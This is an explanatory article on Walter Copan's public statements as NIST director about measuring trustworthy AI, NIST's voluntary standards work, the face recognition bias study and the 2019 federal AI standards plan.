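# Walter Copan on trustworthy AI: measurement, standards and adoption in his public statements as NIST director

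## Who Walter Copan is and what NIST does

Walter G. Copan is an American chemist and technology executive who directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) from October 2017 to January 2021. NIST is the US government's measurement laboratory, in the Department of Commerce. During Copan's term the White House gave the agency its first formal role in standards for artificial intelligence (AI), and Copan explained that role to Congress. He argued that measurements can be used to judge whether an AI system deserves trust, that people and firms adopt AI when they trust it, and that standards turn this adoption into American leadership.

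Trustworthy AI, in this usage, means AI with properties, such as accuracy and reliability, that justify relying on it. People can trust a system that lacks these properties and distrust one that has them, so Copan's argument needs a link between having the properties and being trusted. Later federal AI policy uses much of the same vocabulary. It may have come from him, or he and later officials may have drawn on the same sources. Judging which is more likely requires some knowledge of Copan, NIST and the kinds of text that record his words.

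### From chemistry to technology transfer

Copan grew up in Cleveland, Ohio, and completed a double degree in chemistry and music at Case Western Reserve University in 1975. He then worked for the Lubrizol Corporation, a specialty chemicals company, for 28 years, with a break for a doctorate in physical chemistry. His dissertation used nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals molecular structure through the behavior of atomic nuclei in a magnetic field, to study the light-sensitive protein in the eye. Back at Lubrizol he ran groups in analytical research and spectroscopy, so he had worked with precise measurement long before he became director of NIST.

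Later in his career, he worked in technology transfer, moving inventions from laboratories into products through licenses, partnerships and new companies. He led Lubrizol's licensing business from 1999 to 2003 and then licensed inventions for the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. After five years as chief technology officer of Clean Diesel Technologies, he took charge of commercialization at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2010. There he led work on a new type of contract between companies and the Department of Energy's laboratories.

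Copan appeared before the Senate commerce committee as a nominee on September 27, 2017. In his prepared *Statement of Walter G. Copan* (2017), he called himself "first and foremost a scientist" and said standards had the power "to drive economic growth". He therefore saw standards in general as an economic tool before he applied that view to AI.

NIST had lacked a permanent director since January 2017, when Willie May stepped down and Kent Rochford became acting director, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Copan's official biography, attached to his testimony in *A Review of the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2019), gives October 5, 2017 as the date of his confirmation. The Senate vote was unanimous, and he became the agency's 16th director, according to Competition Policy International's profile *Walter Copan*. He left in January 2021, when the first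 Trump administration ended. He has since been vice president for research and technology transfer at the Colorado School of Mines and co-founded a project on American innovation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Copan said little or nothing about AI when he made his case for the job in 2017. In his prepared statement, he named cybersecurity, quantum computing and communications, the Internet of Things, biomedical measurement and advanced manufacturing, but not AI. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation also asked him in a questionnaire for the top three challenges facing NIST. His answers, printed with the hearing in the committee's *Nominations to the Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2019), were the integrity of NIST's programs under tight budgets, cybersecurity, and industry's growing demand for measurement. Under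 the third, he listed growth areas including "next generation computing", the closest he came to mentioning AI in those answers.

When Senator John Thune asked him at the hearing how he would set priorities, Copan spoke of cybersecurity, biology, radio spectrum, manufacturing and technology transfer. Ambrose (2017) reported in *NIST Director and NOAA Deputy Administrator Nominees Set to Sail Through Senate* that senators asked him little else. The absence of AI from his answer reflects Washington's priorities that autumn as well as his own, since the senators were most concerned about hurricanes.

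### An agency that measures and does not regulate

In 2019, staff of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology described NIST as "a non-regulatory agency" whose mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness. Their briefing paper appears in *A Review of the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2019), the record of a hearing on NIST's budget. In practice, NIST scientists measure things, test products and methods, publish the results and help write standards. They can report, for example, that face recognition software makes more errors with some groups of people than with others, but they cannot order a company to fix the software or stop selling it. They also do not license AI systems or fine their makers.

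However, Representative Frank Lucas said at the same hearing that NIST sets mandatory cybersecurity standards for federal agencies, while private firms can choose whether to follow its advice.

Copan treated NIST's lack of regulatory power as an asset. He told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that companies had encouraged NIST to write a guide to managing privacy risks because they faced a patchwork of privacy rules in the United States and abroad. He said they valued a document built on best practice and "not a regulatory approach, a checkbox kind of mindset". NIST later made its guide to AI risks voluntary too. Firms have less reason to hide a weakness from an agency that cannot punish them for it, but a firm with a bad product can ignore a voluntary guide, and NIST cannot force it to comply.

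Most of the agency's work rests on measurement science, or metrology, the study of how to measure things accurately and comparably. For example, NIST keeps official US time with atomic clocks, and satellite navigation depends on time of that precision. A receiver works out its position from how long radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals travel about 30 centimeters in a billionth of a second, so a small clock error causes a large position error. All the clocks in the system must also agree with one another.

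A technical standard is an agreed written specification, test method or set of terms for a technology. A standard for smoke alarms might specify the type and amount of smoke that must trigger the alarm, and how a laboratory should produce that smoke. Two laboratories can then test the same alarm and expect the same result. Representative Haley Stevens, who chaired the 2019 hearing, cited smoke alarms as an example of a household product whose performance NIST's measurements and standards have helped check.

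At NIST, the word "standard" can also refer to a physical reference, such as a sample of known composition that a forensic laboratory uses to check its instruments. Copan called written standards "documentary standards" to distinguish them from physical ones, and he described making them as "a negotiation process". The distinction matters for AI because scientists can establish what a physical reference contains by measuring it, but a written standard also reflects what the negotiating parties were willing to accept.

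Most American standards are voluntary consensus standards, which interested parties negotiate in a standards body and nobody must follow unless a law or contract requires it. Ann Marie Buerkle, who testified alongside Copan at his nomination hearing, explained the system most clearly. She was acting chair of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which, unlike NIST, can issue binding rules. The commission had started on a mandatory rule for recreational off-highway vehicles. Its staff then worked with manufacturers and consumer groups to develop a test of the vehicles' side-to-side stability. This led to a voluntary standard that, in the staff's view, dealt with the hazard.

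Buerkle argued for this route on the grounds that companies comply with a standard they helped to write. Senator Richard Blumenthal, questioning her before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, offered portable generators as a counterexample. They give off carbon monoxide and can kill people who run them indoors. Senator Bill Nelson had already counted eleven such deaths in Florida after Hurricane Irma. Buerkle hoped that the industry would circulate a ballot by the end of the year on a voluntary standard for automatic shutoff, but she could not say when safer machines would be on sale. Blumenthal objected to the delay. Negotiation can produce a better test and wider compliance, but a known danger can remain while the parties talk.

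NIST works on AI standards within this system. Its experts sit on the committees, provide them with measurements and coordinate the positions of federal agencies, and its director advises the president on standards policy. According to Representative Jim Baird, more than 400 NIST employees took part in international standards work in 2019. The work has continued since Copan left. In March 2026 Arvind Raman, then the nominee for director, told senators that American leadership in global standards-setting was "vitally important", according to Nextgov's *NIST director nominee commits to support AI standards-setting, manufacturing* (2026).

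### Executive Order 13859

In Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, President Donald Trump directed NIST to issue a plan for how the federal government should take part in developing technical standards and related tools for AI. The purpose was to support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems that use AI technologies, wording that NIST's *Industries of the Future* repeats from the order. NIST published the plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI*, that August.

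An executive order directs federal agencies, and this part of the order directed NIST to write a plan for the others. It gave NIST no authority over companies that build or sell AI, and it did not set a test that an AI system must pass to count as trustworthy. It left NIST and the standards bodies to work out what the three adjectives meant and how anyone could measure them.

Copan testified to the House about NIST's AI work in April 2019, two months after the order, which his written testimony does not cite. The White House was already using "trustworthy" to describe the kind of AI it wanted, so he cannot have introduced the word into federal policy at that hearing. But he told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that NIST co-led the expert committee on AI at the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies.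 NIST staff may therefore have helped write the order's language before they received it as an instruction, though the dates don't show whether they did.

### How to read his statements

Copan made five main statements to Congress, the first as nominee at his nomination hearing on September 27, 2017. As director, he testified to the Senate on January 30, 2018, in a statement published as *One Year Later* (2018), and at the House budget hearing on April 9, 2019. He testified to the Senate again in January 2020, on the "industries of the future", and to the House on March 11, 2020, in a statement published as *Reauthorization of the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2020).

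These statements differ in how much they show about Copan's own views. Written testimony carries the director's name, but it is agency text, and the two statements from 2020 suggest that little of it may be personal. Their passages on AI are almost word for word the same. In January, NIST planned to launch a robotics competition "later this month"; in March, Copan reported that the agency had "recently" launched it. A promise to publish draft principles on explainable AI "later in January" appears in the March statement without the date but otherwise unchanged. A sentence about trust that appears in both documents therefore counts as a single statement of NIST's position, not as evidence that Copan kept returning to a favorite theme.

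The written answers that followed the 2019 hearing belong in the same category as the testimony. Legislators addressed their questions to Copan, but the replies are headed "NIST Response" and refer to the agency in the third person. His spoken opening that day also stays close to the prepared text and repeats its praise for NIST's part in redefining the international units of measurement.

Copan's spoken answers to legislators are better evidence of his own wording than his written testimony, as the 2019 hearing illustrates. The administration wanted to end federal money for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advise small manufacturers. In his written testimony, Copan described the cut neutrally and noted that the centers would have to find other funds. When asked about it at the hearing, he called the program "a long-term success for this Nation". Representative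 Bill Foster, who had pressed him about other cuts, said that he could "read between the lines".

Copan was speaking for an administration and defending its budget. The budget request would have cut NIST by about 30 percent, from $985.5 million to $686.8 million, while adding $8 million for AI, for a total of $24 million. AI was one of the few areas of growth he could offer the committee, so he had a reason to stress its importance whatever he privately thought. He did not claim to have chosen the priorities. When Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson asked what analysis they were based on, he replied that he did not "have the exact insight", though NIST had been "at the table" when the administration defined the key industries of the future.

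## Measurement as the basis for trust in AI

In April 2019, Copan quoted Grace Hopper, a US Navy admiral and computer pioneer, to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology: "One accurate measurement is worth a thousand expert opinions." He was explaining why industry, universities and government need NIST, and had not yet turned to AI. But he and the agency applied the same reasoning to AI, holding that if a system deserves trust, someone should be able to show it by measurement.

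Copan's testimony and NIST's written answers to senators contain all the steps of this argument, though not in order. First, NIST names the properties that make an AI system trustworthy and defines each one precisely enough that different laboratories mean the same thing by it. It then finds a way to measure each property, tests systems and publishes the results. Users, buyers and legislators decide what to rely on, because NIST has no power to decide for them.

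After the January 2020 Senate hearing, NIST described part of this sequence to Senator Roy Blunt, calling the work of defining concepts "what to measure" and the work of developing metrics, benchmarks and testbeds "how to measure". A benchmark is a fixed task for comparing systems, and a testbed is a controlled setting for testing them. In reply to Senator Maria Cantwell, NIST promised to keep publishing data on how AI systems perform, including their statistical biases, to inform policymakers, producers, users and the public.

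NIST already had experience with shared tests. It says its MNIST dataset of handwritten digits is among the most widely used for training and testing AI systems. Testing two systems on the same digits lets anyone compare their accuracy.

### How the wording grew

In his written testimony of April 2019, Copan proposed resources to help users "train and test AI systems, model AI behavior and compare systems", but he did not call AI "trustworthy". In his spoken opening that day, he listed "trusted AI applications" among the technologies that needed NIST's work, alongside drones and self-driving vehicles, though "trusted" describes how people treat a system, whether or not it deserves their trust.

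At a hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Representative Haley Stevens remarked that foreign partners were waiting for the United States to lead on AI and asked how NIST worked with other agencies. Copan replied that NIST could advance American leadership because it was capable of "using measurements to assure the trustworthiness" of AI systems.

Stevens had not used the word, but committee staff wrote in their briefing paper for the hearing that NIST's work included measuring "AI trustworthiness issues", and they listed five. They cited the president's budget request and NIST's website, so the agency had probably used the phrase before Copan said it to Congress.

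By January 2020, Copan had divided NIST's AI work into three areas. The first was trustworthy AI, and the other two were the use of AI in NIST's own research, for example to discover new materials, and the development of standards. In his written testimony, he said NIST was seeking ways to measure, define and characterize accuracy, reliability, privacy, robustness and explainability.

Copan did not define these terms there. In ordinary technical use, accuracy is how often a system's outputs are correct, and reliability is whether it keeps performing as expected over time. A system protects privacy if it does not expose information about people. It is robust if it still works when the input is unusual or someone is trying to fool it. It is explainable if people can find out why it produced a given output.

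The list was not yet stable, as four versions from less than a year or so show:

| Source | Properties listed |
|---|---|
| Staff of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, April 2019 | Privacy, security, explainability, resilience, reliability |
| Copan's written testimony, NIST, January 2020 | Accuracy, reliability, privacy, robustness, explainability |
| First written answer to Blunt, NIST, 2020 | Accuracy, bias, security, safety, reliability |
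| Second written answer to Blunt, NIST, 2020 | Accuracy, reliability, safety, security, explainability, freedom from bias |

Reliability is the only attribute in all four lists. Blunt's question named accuracy, reliability, safety, security and bias, and NIST's first answer listed the same five in a different order. NIST dropped privacy from both answers. It may have adopted the senator's list because it had no settled definition of trustworthy AI.

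### Face recognition as a worked example

In his January 2020 testimony, Copan gave several examples of work on trustworthy AI. Most were plans or drafts, but one, a study of face recognition, had already produced test results. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka measured whether the software makes more errors with some groups of people than with others, and NIST published their study in December 2019 as *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (NISTIR 8280).

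Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. It compares two such lists to calculate a similarity score, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Most operators use one threshold for everyone, so a group whose members tend to get higher scores when compared with one another will have more false positives.

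The researchers ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. All four recorded age and sex, but only the mugshots recorded race. For the others, the team used country of birth instead, and compared 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

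They tested the software on two tasks. One-to-one matching checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone. One-to-many matching searches a database for a person, as when police try to identify a suspect.

False positive rates in one-to-one matching often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. With a hundredfold difference, a threshold that wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 impostors from one country would wrongly accept 1 in 100 from another. On the immigration application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times higher for women than for men, and also higher for children and the elderly. False negative rates varied less, usually by a factor of less than three.

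Some algorithms did not fit this pattern. Several from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training photographs affect these rates, though the team did not test this. In one-to-many searches of 1.6 million mugshots, NIST reported more false positives for African American women, but some of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives between groups. Grother and colleagues therefore declined to average results across algorithms, which they said would be like averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

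They did not look for the causes of the differences or use images from social media or surveillance video. They tested algorithms developers had submitted, many of them prototypes, rather than finished products. They advised anyone running a face recognition system to measure its accuracy on their own images.

In some police investigations, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, however weak the resemblance, and a person chooses among them. The outcome depends heavily on that person's judgment, which the study did not cover. The researchers also did not say how large a difference between groups is acceptable. They wrote that this limit "has never been formally specified in any biometric application".

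Participation in the study was voluntary. Microsoft took part but Amazon did not, so the study had no results for the face recognition software Amazon sold to American police. Amazon's cloud-based software did not work with NIST's testing procedures, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*, though the agency was talking to the company about future tests.

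Readers drew opposite conclusions from the published figures. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website, took them as further evidence that the technology was "not ready for prime-time" and called for a pause in government use. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, read them favorably and cited a think tank paper whose title called the best algorithms "neither racist nor sexist". The Los Angeles Times (2019) had written on the day of publication that the study was unlikely to settle the dispute. Both sides could find support in the study because most algorithms performed unevenly, but a few of the best did not.

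What NIST publishes can also influence which faults developers try to fix. NIST had been giving developers figures on demographic differences since 2017, hoping they would reduce those differences. But Grother and colleagues acknowledged that developers entered the tests mainly to lower their overall false negative rates. NIST planned to change how it reported accuracy to give developers a reason to equalize false positive rates too.

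### Explanations and deepfakes

Face recognition suits this method because each comparison has a right answer, but explainability is harder to test. By December 2020, NIST had released for public comment the draft principles Copan had promised, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Under the draft, a system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should operate only within the limits of what it was designed for. A doctor and a patient may need different explanations of the same diagnosis, so a single score for explainability would hide whether each of them can understand the explanation.

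At the January 2020 hearing, Senator Cantwell asked how the United States could lead the opposition to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Researchers at the University of Washington had told her that people could still detect them, but that AI might eventually make them too good to detect.

Copan replied that the principles of AI had to be "used correctly", and that tools and standards would help ensure appropriate use. He said NIST had published reports on adversarial machine learning, the study of how to attack or fool AI systems, and was funding technology for the early assessment of deepfakes. Cantwell then asked whether he worried that false information could already set off an international incident. Copan did not say, and spoke instead of the need for "the underpinning of data" to guide policy and of NIST's mission to provide tools, standards and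 "measurement insights".

His answer applies best to detection software, which NIST could test on a mixture of real and fake videos. But a good test of detectors would not make fakes easier to detect. A voluntary standard for trustworthy AI would not stop someone who makes fakes to deceive people, and a more accurate and reliable system would help that person do it. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, made a narrower case for research at the same hearing, saying that lawmakers and regulators were "a little bit hamstringed" without technology to identify deepfakes. Cantwell was still worried at the end of the exchange.

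### The August 2020 workshop and the missing definitions

One of the plainest statements of the measurement argument outside Congress came on August 6, 2020, when NIST opened a series of online workshops on trustworthy AI. In opening remarks that NIST published, the speaker said that principles of trustworthiness become "practically useless" if nobody can describe their building blocks, and that these had to be "ultimately measurable". The speaker also cited a management principle, "what you measure is what you focus upon". NIST's agenda lists both Copan and Charles Romine, the head of its Information Technology Laboratory, under "Welcome & Keynote", so either man could have been the speaker.

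NIST acknowledged "little agreement on what constitutes trustworthy AI" on the event's page, *Exploring AI Trustworthiness* (2020). Twelve days later it held a workshop that it hoped would bring the field closer to agreeing on what "bias" meant (NIST, 2020). It then sponsored another workshop, whose organizers were asked to clarify trustworthiness by exploring its attributes instead of starting from a definition, according to the National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021). Late in Copan's term, NIST was still working on the first two steps of the argument, naming the properties and defining them.

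This was also NIST's reason for moving slowly. Blunt had asked whether NIST would write a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI, like its cybersecurity guide. NIST replied that this "may be premature", because the cybersecurity guide had drawn on mature technology and wide expertise that AI did not yet have. It would first develop measurements for separate aspects of trustworthiness. NIST published an AI framework in 2023, after Copan had left.

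### What measurement leaves undecided

A single aspect can have several reasonable measures, so measuring the aspects separately does not remove the difficulty. In the mugshot tests, black people had the lowest false negative rates but elevated false positive rates. Two researchers could both measure correctly and still reach different conclusions because they defined "bias" differently. One who counted only false negatives would conclude that the software worked best for black people, and one who counted only false positives, that it put them at greater risk of a wrongful match than white people.

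Grother and colleagues recommended reporting both rates for each group at the same threshold. They also warned against applying results from one kind of software to another. Two studies had found that software for guessing a person's sex performed poorly on black women, and many people had cited them as evidence against face recognition, which the studies did not test. Better reporting prevents such mistakes, but people still have to decide which errors matter most.

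They also have to decide how many errors are too many. If a phone fails to recognize its owner, the owner can try again, but a false match in a police search can lead to a false accusation, so an error rate that is acceptable for the phone could be too high for the search. NIST's position was that it supplies "data and clarity" for such decisions and leaves them to others. But Copan had spoken of using measurements to "assure" trustworthiness. Measurements can do that only after someone has decided how good a system must be, and for face recognition nobody had formally set a limit on differences between groups.

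Deserving trust is also different from receiving it. On its AI page of December 2020, NIST described its work on standards and metrics as critical "to ensure public trust". Published results can have that effect directly only if people hear about them, understand them and change their minds. The face recognition study came with more than 1,200 pages of charts, and most people whose faces the software scans will never read them. They may trust a bad system because it is convenient or comes from a familiar company. An honest test can also reduce trust, and should when the system is poor.

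NIST gave its best reply when Senator Jerry Moran asked how standards would increase public trust. It pointed to their use in contracts between businesses, in consumer products and in support of regulation. A hospital could require a supplier to pass a test, and its patients would benefit without knowing the test existed. This is more plausible than expecting the public to follow test results, but it depends on a good test and on a buyer or regulator who insists on it.

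The quality of tests has become a more pressing concern as AI systems have become more general. The face recognition team knew which photographs showed the same person, but someone testing a chatbot's legal advice usually doesn't have correct answers to every question a client might ask, and may use exam questions instead. A high score shows that the chatbot can answer those questions, but it may not show that the chatbot's advice is sound. This is a question of validity, which is whether a test measures what its users think it measures.

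Many modern AI evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured, let alone of whether the measurements are valid, according to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In an article carried by the trade magazine Quality Digest, CAISI proposed applying the methods of metrology, including estimates of how uncertain each result is. If CAISI is right, a developer can publish an impressive score without showing that its system has the property the score is supposed to measure.

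Kratsios has also called for clearer standards for AI evaluations. He said tests for particular sectors will be possible if people can do "a much better job" of defining standards for evaluations in general, Alder reported for FedScoop, a news site on government technology. Organizations are already choosing AI systems. At an exposition in Washington in May 2026, NIST researchers called practical evaluations key to putting AI to use, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026).

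## Standards, market adoption and American leadership

In written testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2020, Copan said NIST wanted to develop a foundation for trust in AI that "results in new research outcomes and an expanded commercial marketplace". He called confidence and trust "essential for adoption" and said NIST's methods, tools and standards could provide a basis for them. He also wanted the United States to have a "strong, persuasive, and consistent voice" in standards bodies around the world.

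On this reasoning, buyers are more willing to buy an AI system they have reason to trust, so the market grows. If Americans help write the standards for that market, American companies can prepare for them early and are less likely to face requirements that favor a foreign rival.

Copan offered no survey or sales figures to support a word as strong as "essential." In the same passage, he wrote that international investment in AI was "exploding" while companies and governments were still looking for greater confidence in it, so doubts had not kept investors away. His example of commercial success was phone translation. NIST scientists had worked with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency on smartphone systems that let US marines talk with Pashto speakers. He said this work had sped up products from Microsoft and Google, but he did not say that trust had contributed to their success.

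The weaker claim, that good tests help hesitant buyers, is easier to defend. *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), the standards plan NIST wrote in response to Executive Order 13859, gives an example. NIST had developed standard tests for emergency response robots, and buyers used the results to compare models. A fire department cannot easily run such tests itself, so whether it buys a robot at all could depend on published results.

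Copan said little in this argument about people whom AI might hurt. In the AI passage of his March testimony, he mentioned bias, vulnerabilities, and the "limitations and appropriate uses" of AI tools. He used the word "safely" once, about the hardware that runs AI systems, and safety was not among the five properties he listed in 2020. His emphasis partly reflects NIST's mission, which is to promote innovation and competitiveness. But the person who buys an AI system is often not the person it can harm. Landlords may trust and buy screening software that wrongly rejects some good tenants, as long as enough good ones get through, even though the rejected tenants have good reason to distrust it.

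### The budget request for fiscal 2020

In April 2019, Copan told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that an extra $8 million for AI would pay for research, measurements and standards "supporting the market adoption of AI technologies". The increase was part of a $686.8 million budget request that would have cut NIST's budget by about $300 million. Committee staff wrote that NIST would lose 400 employees under the request, or about 17 percent of its scientists and engineers. Representative Haley Stevens said the cut would do "irreversible damage".

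The administration proposed cutting the budget line that included AI, called Advanced Communications, Networks, and Scientific Data Systems, by 41.2 percent to $40.2 million. That implies an earlier budget of about $68 million. Because AI was to gain $8 million, the rest of the line would have lost about $36 million. The proposal would have ended work on cloud computing, the protection of internet infrastructure, and the exchange of medical records between computer systems. Some of this work could also have helped organizations adopt AI, since a diagnostic system is of little use to a hospital if it cannot read the hospital's records.

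Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson asked Copan what the budget would do to American leadership in international standards. He replied that NIST would do "the very best it can" with the money it received, then described failing water and electrical systems and flooded buildings without returning to standards. Johnson had already noted that a 35-day government shutdown the previous winter had kept NIST out of international discussions on emerging technologies, and that the administration now wanted to lay off experts the agency needed for those discussions.

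Copan was more forthcoming when Representative Jim Baird asked why NIST sends its staff to standards committees. He said the United States faced, for the first time, "a highly organized international competition for standards setting". Other countries, he said, were seeking to lead committees in order to dominate them, while American companies were free to negotiate for their own interests and NIST sometimes struggled to get them to speak "with one voice". Later in the hearing he named China as the organized competitor. The competition he described was a reason to send more experts to the committees, which would be hard to do while cutting 400 jobs, but he did not draw that conclusion.

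After the hearing, the committee asked NIST about a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A 1979 trade law required NIST to monitor whether the United States was adequately represented in private international standards work, and the auditors had found that it was not doing so. NIST described its experts' contributions and the information it shared among agencies, but did not say whether it would start monitoring. Without monitoring, it is hard to know how far the American position had weakened or whether the $8 million would improve it.

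Congress did not accept the cut. NIST received more than $1 billion for fiscal 2020, according to Nextgov's *NIST Works on the Industries of the Future* (2020), and the administration then requested $738 million for fiscal 2021. Johnson told Copan at the March 2020 hearing that she knew it could be hard for science agency heads to "defend indefensible budgets".

### The workshop of May 30, 2019

Seven weeks after the budget hearing, NIST held a workshop at its Maryland campus to gather advice for the standards plan. More than 400 people took part, about half of them online. Copan had ten minutes for opening remarks before a panel with speakers from Microsoft, Nvidia and the White House. Participants then discussed which AI standards already existed and how the government should get involved. In the afternoon, officials responsible for transportation, medical devices and health records described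 what their agencies needed.

Copan said AI standards were meant to make agencies less vulnerable to threats and to establish public confidence, according to Edwards (2019) in *NIST Holds Workshop for AI Standards Development Effort; Walter Copan Quoted*. Both aims come from the executive order. He also said that "we're living in an environment where there's concern" and that people needed to work together to "make the most of this technology while ensuring safety, privacy and security". He treated safety as a condition here, which he did not do in the AI passage of his 2020 testimony. But in the remarks Edwards quoted, he did not say what people were worried about or who might be hurt.

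### The August 2019 standards plan

NIST also published a request for information, which drew 97 comments, and consulted other agencies and the White House committee on AI. It released a draft on July 2 and submitted the final plan on August 9, a day before the deadline.

The plan names nine areas that AI standards should cover: shared terms and concepts, data and knowledge, the way people interact with AI, metrics, networking, methods of testing systems and reporting the results, safety, risk management, and trustworthiness. In NIST's survey of existing work, trustworthiness was the only area with no standards available yet.

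NIST's plan lists seven characteristics that trustworthiness standards cover: accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security. A text box adds accountability. NIST's request for information three months earlier gave accuracy, transparency, security, privacy and robustness as examples. Transparency and robustness are close to explainability and resiliency, but the plan puts privacy in a separate table of "non-technical" standards that inform policy, along with governance and ethics. By January 2020, Copan had put privacy back on the list and dropped safety and security.

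The plan also links trust to adoption, but less strongly than Copan did. NIST called increasing trust in AI technologies "a key element in accelerating their adoption", while Copan's word "essential" implies that people will not use technologies they do not trust. Trump had already linked standards to the market in the executive order, which called for standards that would enable new AI industries and the adoption of AI by existing ones.

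NIST made four recommendations:

- Federal agencies should coordinate their work on AI standards, with a standards coordinator appointed by an interagency subcommittee, and should train staff and give them a career path in the field.
- The government should fund research on how to build trustworthiness into standards, including metrics and datasets for assessing it.
- Agencies should work with companies and universities on standards, benchmarks and testbeds.
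- The United States should promote its priorities abroad, cooperate with "like-minded countries" and track the standards strategies of foreign governments.

NIST described four levels of involvement in standards bodies, from monitoring a committee's work to leading it, and let each agency decide which bodies to join and how involved to be. Timing was one difficulty. If a committee writes a standard before people understand the technology, it may lock in a poor design. If it waits too long, established companies may have too much invested in their own products to change them.

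NIST also warned in the plan that standards written without enough American involvement might "exclude or disadvantage U.S.-based companies", and that some governments used standards to support their own industries at the expense of open competition. It wanted agencies to promote American priorities and to favor standards that do not discriminate or act as trade barriers. These aims are compatible as long as American companies do well in open markets. The plan does not cover what agencies should do if an open process produces a standard that favors a foreign competitor.

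When NIST released the plan, Copan said it would help the government support "flexible and inclusive" standards, according to NIST's *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*. He spoke of maintaining American leadership through research, work with industry and academia, and engagement with the international standards community. His statement did not mention trust, but Michael Kratsios called public trust, security and privacy "critical components" of the government's approach. A congressional committee later asked for a report on what the Department of Commerce had done to carry out the recommendations, according to NIST's reply.

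### Leading "in a trustworthy and ethical manner"

By March 2020, twelve NIST experts were working in SC 42, the main international committee on AI standards. Copan wrote that NIST was also working with Google, Intel, Microsoft, Oracle and others to agree on common American positions for the committee.

At the hearing, Copan said that important standardization work was needed so that the United States could lead the world in applying AI "in a trustworthy and ethical manner", according to Edwards (2020), in *Walter Copan Talks NIST's AI, Quantum Computing Work at House Subcommittee Hearing*. His statement presents leadership as the goal, and trustworthiness and ethics as the way to pursue it.

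Copan had not used the word "ethical" in the AI passage of his written testimony, and NIST had been cautious about it in 2019. The people NIST consulted for the plan broadly agreed that ethics should influence AI standards, but NIST wrote that it was "not clear how that should be done". It added that technical standards cannot settle every ethical issue. For example, a laboratory can measure how often face recognition software makes mistakes, but no measurement can determine whether the police should use it at a protest. Standards can therefore do more for Copan's goal of "trustworthy" AI than for his goal of "ethical" AI.

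### Voluntary standards and binding rules

The obvious objection to relying on voluntary standards is that companies can ignore them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2020) came close to making this objection in a statement to the Senate for the January 2020 hearing at which Copan testified. It urged the United States to adopt the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, whose signatories wanted them "adopted in national law", but it did not mention NIST or argue that voluntary standards cannot replace law.

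The guidelines consist of rights, obligations and prohibitions. People would have a right to know the basis of an AI decision about them and to have a person make the final decision. Institutions would have to ensure that AI decisions are accurate, reliable and valid, and adequately evaluate a system's risks before using it. Copan also listed accuracy and reliability, but as properties for NIST to measure rather than as duties for institutions.

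EPIC also described the complaint it had filed with the Federal Trade Commission against HireVue, a recruiting company. EPIC alleged that HireVue's practices were unfair and deceptive, and cited the company's failure to meet the guidelines and the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Neither document was binding on HireVue, so EPIC had to bring the complaint under an existing consumer protection law.

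In April 2019, Copan defended the voluntary approach to privacy and cybersecurity, not AI, before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. He contrasted frameworks with a "checkbox kind of mindset" and said industry valued them because they "always" looked to managing risks and threats. This is a good argument in cybersecurity because attackers change their methods, and a company that has completed last year's checklist may still be exposed. The company also suffers when an attack succeeds, so it has its own reasons to follow good advice.

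The argument is weaker when most of the harm falls on other people, as with the rejected tenants. And Copan himself said that the patchwork of binding privacy rules had helped create demand for voluntary guidance.

Voluntary standards can also make binding rules easier to enforce. Federal agencies already write them into regulations and purchasing contracts. In a comment that NIST reprinted in its plan, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, gave the example of a law requiring courts to make their decisions transparent. The center argued that without a standard defining algorithmic transparency and how to measure it, it can be very hard to judge whether an AI system complies. The right EPIC proposed, to know the basis of a decision, would be hard to enforce for the same reason. Lawmakers would still have to pass such laws, because NIST has no power to do so.

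The dispute was still open in July 2026. The White House was discussing voluntary safety and security standards with leading AI companies and considering an independent regulator, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Members of both chambers of Congress introduced bills that would require testing before release and a way to shut down the most powerful systems.

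### The July 2026 testimony

Copan returned to the Senate on July 21, 2026, this time as a private witness, for a hearing on science, standards and competition with China. In *Measuring What Matters*, Copan (2026) wrote mainly about standards, patents and Chinese competition. He did not use the phrase "trustworthy AI", but he applied "trusted" to supply chains and partnerships to describe whether countries and companies can rely on one another.

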